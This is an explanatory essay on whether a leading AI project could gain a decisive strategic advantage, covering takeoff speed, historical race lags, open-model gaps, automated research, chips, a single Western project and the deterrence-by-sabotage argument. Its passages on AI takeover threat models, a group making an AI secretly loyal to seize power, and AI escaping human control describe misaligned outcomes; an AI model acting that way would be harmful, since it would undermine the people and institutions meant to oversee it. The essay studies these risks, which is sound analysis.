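Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the most extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, which a project has if it is far enough ahead, in technology and in other ways, "to achieve complete world domination".

Bostrom thinks whether one project gains a lasting lead depends mainly on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably complete it before any other project begins its own. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none will get far ahead. If its length is somewhere in between, either could happen.

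His example of the middle case is a takeoff that lasts a year, with the second project six months behind the first. For nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. Then it reaches the "crossover", after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and the rest of the takeoff takes three months. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower started in month 6, so it reaches its crossover in month 15. By then the leader has had a superintelligent system for three months and could use it to disable the follower.

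Bostrom thinks the winning project need not be large. Copying a human brain in software would take a big programme, but a small team might need only one last idea to build AI, especially if other researchers had published most of the earlier work. A small team looks less likely to win now that leading developers depend on data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars.

A small team might not keep control of its work. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and thought a powerful state might steal, buy or destroy a foreign one. He also acknowledged that intelligence agencies could fail to recognise a coming takeoff. American officials watched AI closely in 2026 but left the companies independent, so either they saw no takeoff coming or Bostrom was wrong about how they would respond.

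Budget size also affects how much more productive a project must become to gain a decisive advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, includes an estimate that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. Ten thousand times $1 billion is $10 trillion. A company that spends $220 billion a year, as Amazon plans to, would reach the same total by becoming about 45 times as productive. The comparison is crude because spending is not output, but it suggests that today's budgets have made a decisive advantage easier to reach.

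Christiano thought a dominant company was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. He accepted that a very fast change in ability could give one project a decisive advantage, particularly if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### Twelve months against eighteen

Suppose the leading project has 12 months of work left, the follower has 18, and a crash programme triples the speed of whichever project gets it.

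| Who gets the money | Leader finishes | Follower finishes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Both at once | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| Leader only | Month 4 | Month 18 | 14 months |
| Leader at once, follower three months later | Month 4 | Month 8 | 4 months |
| Follower only | Month 12 | Month 6 | Follower wins by 6 months |

Funding both projects brings AGI eight months closer and cuts the lead by two-thirds. Funding only the leader more than doubles the lead. In a real race the rival would probably respond after a delay. If that delay were three months, the lead would still be shorter than if neither project had been funded. But the delay can be much longer, as when Soviet leaders waited more than three years to approve a landing programme to compete with Apollo.

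The example assumes that money triples everyone's speed, which is optimistic. A training run takes months whatever the budget, and a project that still lacks an important idea can't simply buy one. The same sum may also help the follower more, because the leader has to find out what works and the follower can copy it. A single theft could save the follower months of work.

Scarce supplies have the opposite effect. If the leader's government buys up the chips or bans their export, the follower's money may hardly speed up its work, and the result will be closer to the third row.

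The table also stops at AGI, but the leader's AI would keep improving after that. What the leader could do in those two, four or 14 months matters more than how many months it has. When funding speeds up both projects, the lead gets shorter in months, but the follower is still behind by the same amount of work. When the leader finishes in month 4, the follower has work left that would have taken six months at the old pace, which is the gap they started with.

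### Lags in past races

Bostrom lists six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted, and gives the year each country got them and the approximate gap.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
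| Human space flight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The median lag is 20 months. Bostrom concludes that lags typically last from a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

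Several of the lags depend on what counts as finishing. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 used a weaker design than the American one, so the 36-month lag is measured to a comparable Soviet test in 1955. The first American in space did not orbit the Earth, and if the contest was to put someone in orbit, the United States was ten months behind. The table lists the United States as first with intercontinental missiles, although the Soviet Union flew one in 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. With AGI, what counts as finishing would be even more open to dispute.

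Bostrom's figures for other countries show that the leader at one stage of a race can fall behind at the next. France tested a fission bomb four years before China did, but tested a hydrogen bomb a year after China.

Mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison, since they need no factories. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers discovered two important methods of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. They kept the methods secret, but academics discovered them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

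### How far behind the followers are now

Companies don't publish results for models they haven't released, so outsiders can compare only public ones. Most measurements compare closed models, which customers use through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the figures also roughly indicate the gap between the US and China.

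Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the results. It treats the two models as level if the open one scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

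*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first closed model that scored at least as well.

Other comparisons cover narrower abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes results on hacking. So does Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which reports work by the UK AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 tests, eight of which have questions that developers can't see in advance.

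| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American, since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open behind closed, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open model (Chinese), December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open model, December 3, 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open behind closed at hacking, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
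| Open behind closed at hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open behind closed on public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Open behind closed on private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

The shorter figures probably understate the gap. Epoch's estimate would rise from four months to six if an open model had to beat the closed model's score rather than match it. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which would explain why open models do worse on private ones. Some companies also hold back their strongest models.

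Time lags can also hide large differences in ability. In July 2026 the American and British governments published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

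In one respect, Raschka's figure overstates how far behind the Chinese developer, Moonshot, was. He counted Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, from November 4, when Moonshot released the weights. That was 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. But customers had been able to use Kimi through Moonshot's service since October 23, so the company was at most 52 days behind by this measure. The lag he measured then grew to 93 days because no better open model came out.

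All these lags measure how long the follower took to catch up in the past. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that there is also a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to match what the leader has today. If the leader has just made a big advance, catching up could take much longer than it did last time.

No American company has a long lead over the others either. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists scores on another Artificial Analysis index when the model came out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and the leading models from OpenAI and Google both had 53.

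The trend is some of the best evidence on whether money widens a lead. Capital spending by the largest American technology companies rose fivefold between 2023 and 2026. Epoch found that open models were three months behind on average from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind in early 2026. Chinese companies were also spending more and learning from American models, so nobody can say what the gap would have been otherwise. Still, the extra spending has produced much better models on both sides, and the American lead is not much longer.

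### AI that speeds up AI research

Automated AI research could make a short lead far more valuable. Suppose two projects work at the same pace until their AI is good enough to make research five times faster, and the leader reaches that point six months before the follower. By the time the follower reaches it, the leader has done another 30 months' worth of work at the old pace. Its lead has grown from six months of work to 30, although the follower is still six months behind in calendar time.

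A crash programme that speeds up both projects on the same day shortens the leader's lead in time, because the follower has the same amount of work to catch up on but does it faster. With automated research, by contrast, the leader speeds up first and the follower later. If the leader sold its best research AI, both projects would speed up at nearly the same time, but a company that wanted to stay ahead would have a reason to keep that model to itself.

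Center on Long-Term Risk's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that a project could win this way even if progress were gradual and many groups shared in it. A later note on the essay concedes that the argument "made a big mistake". Such arguments hold only if the leading project stays the same number of months ahead while progress accelerates, and it won't if rivals can use the same tools or copy its results.

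Evidence from 2026 suggests a modest speed-up so far. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). A six-month lead would then be worth about 11 months of work at the usual pace, rather than 30.

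Even 1.9 is probably too high. People have to check what the agents produce, many tasks take longer than four hours, and an experiment uses the same computing time whoever wrote the code. The agents are also better at some tasks than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to customers.

Coming up with new ideas seems to be even harder for AI models. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. An AI that mostly runs other people's experiments would save the leading project time, but would not give it discoveries that a follower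 might take years to match.

The research group METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead has AI that can complete tasks nearly twice as long as its rival's AI can, or, with a seven-month lead, almost four times as long. How much this would speed up the developer's research depends on whether those longer tasks are what now holds research back.

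Money matters because automated research is expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A poorer lab with an equally good model could not run as many copies of it.

### Chips and copying

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power can keep up. The ratio is realistic, because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

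Poorer laboratories might keep up by having better ideas. Scarcity forces them to be efficient, and DeepSeek invented methods that others adopted. But testing ideas takes computing power too, and the leading companies use most of theirs for experiments rather than final training runs. Rich laboratories can also pay researchers more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

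Copying methods is easier. Researchers publish, talk and change jobs, and once one laboratory has succeeded, the others know it can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leader can read its followers' papers just as easily. Even a follower that learned every method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a model with them.

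The third method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Claude's output. In DeepSeek R1's case, about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of its reasoning ability on to smaller models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. Distillation works only on models that the leader lets people use.

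Theft would be quicker than any of these, but a stolen model is out of date as soon as the leader finishes the next one, and the thief still needs chips to run it.

Chips are therefore the hardest advantage for followers to copy, and controlling them is the most likely way for money to widen a lead. However much China funds its companies, they can't buy advanced chips that nobody will sell them. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between the countries was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, had said it might be widening. Public measures since then show no clear widening, though the newest export controls date only from November. In the longer run, China may make enough of its own chips.

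A lead can also reinforce itself through the economy, because better AI brings in customers, whose money buys chips that make the AI better still. A RAND model of two competing economies examines when this turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it, and their hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses a similar two-bloc model and finds that a country might gain a decisive advantage through deployment and infrastructure without having the best AI. The model leaves out allies and other countries, and its results are not forecasts. Still, it suggests a competitive reason for China's emphasis on putting AI into factories and hospitals, which a comparison of the best AI models would miss.

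### One Western project or several

Merging American laboratories might bring larger models forward by about a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power involved. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would change if the West had one project instead of several, and doubt that a merger would be worth the risks.

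A merger would end most of the competition between Western companies, and that competition can tempt them to neglect safety. But regulation could also prevent some of that neglect, and competition has benefits, since companies check one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on China is harder to predict. A longer American lead would leave more time to pause and deal with safety problems. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it hard to pause.

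A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security. It would also be a more tempting target, so spies might start earlier and try harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to prevent model theft by weak attackers than by China, which has the resources to respond to better defences.

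Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to notice if one of them misuses its AI, and a reason to expose it. They also sell their best models widely to keep up with one another. A single project would have no Western competitor and close ties to the president, and a small group inside it could more easily make its AI secretly loyal to them. In the worst case, the group could use that AI to seize power permanently. The government could write rules against this, but Hadshar and Davidson point out that a project could abandon such rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

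They conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. A well-run version of either arrangement would be much better than a badly run version of the other.

Someone more worried about AI escaping human control could accept most of this and still want a merger. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people who work on the problem put it, and they admit that a higher figure might change the answer. They also admit that separate companies may be impossible to secure and that regulation may fail to control the race between them. Both problems look more important after the hacking incidents of 2026 than they did in 2024.

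The claim that China would speed up in response is plausible but incomplete. China could probably merge its laboratories faster than the United States could, but it could not quickly give them more advanced chips, so pooling would help China less than it helped the United States. The lead might then grow, as it does in the example when only the leader can speed up.

Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who favour planning a single project now because they think one is inevitable. They argue that the cost of training will reduce the number of projects, but that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, a second company can enter, take half the revenue and still make a profit. They also suggest ways to stop a leader from gaining a decisive advantage. A government could require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of any model trained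 with a tenth of its best model's effective compute (a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips). If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, tenfold growth would take about 20 months. Effective compute grows faster than training compute alone, so the rule on weights would probably limit a lead to less than that. The rule would also spread strong models more widely, which better security is supposed to prevent.

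### The threat of sabotage

A project far enough ahead to win might provoke its rivals into stopping it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They thought an American Manhattan Project for AGI would be a mistake because the plan assumed that China would accept permanent inferiority rather than act to prevent it.

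The argument runs as follows:

1. A state that built superintelligence first could disarm its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would therefore have a strong reason to act before it finished.
3. They could spy on the project, recruit its staff, corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks, cut off its electricity or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.
4. Large data centres are hard to hide and hard to defend, so some of this would work.
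5. Each state would expect a bid for dominance to fail, and would not make one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They want governments to make the threat more reliable by preparing cyberattacks, telling rivals clearly what would provoke an attack and keeping data centres away from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Here a state would have to strike first, based on a guess about how close a rival's laboratory was to something that nobody can define. Satellites can show how many data centres a rival has, but not whether it has found a better training method. The United States misjudged both the German bomb project and the Soviet lunar programme, and a state that misjudged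 a rival's AI project might attack a harmless one or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one, so an attacker might have to corrupt many runs without anyone noticing. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the plant that supplied Germany's uranium research with heavy water, but it was working again within months. By then the German army had already given up on a bomb. But a delay of a few months would have erased the winner's lead in three of the six races on Bostrom's list, and would erase much of the present American lead in AI.

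The most effective attacks are the least credible as threats. Bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war far worse than losing a technological race. Chinese leaders would have to be almost certain they were about to lose everything before ordering such an attack, and American leaders would have to believe the Chinese were that certain before taking the threat seriously. Cyberattacks are more credible because they carry less risk, but they are easier to recover from.

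A single project would strengthen the threat of attack in some ways, because a rival would know where to aim. Spreading the work over many sites would protect it from a single strike, but it would also make the project harder to monitor and a mistaken attack more likely.
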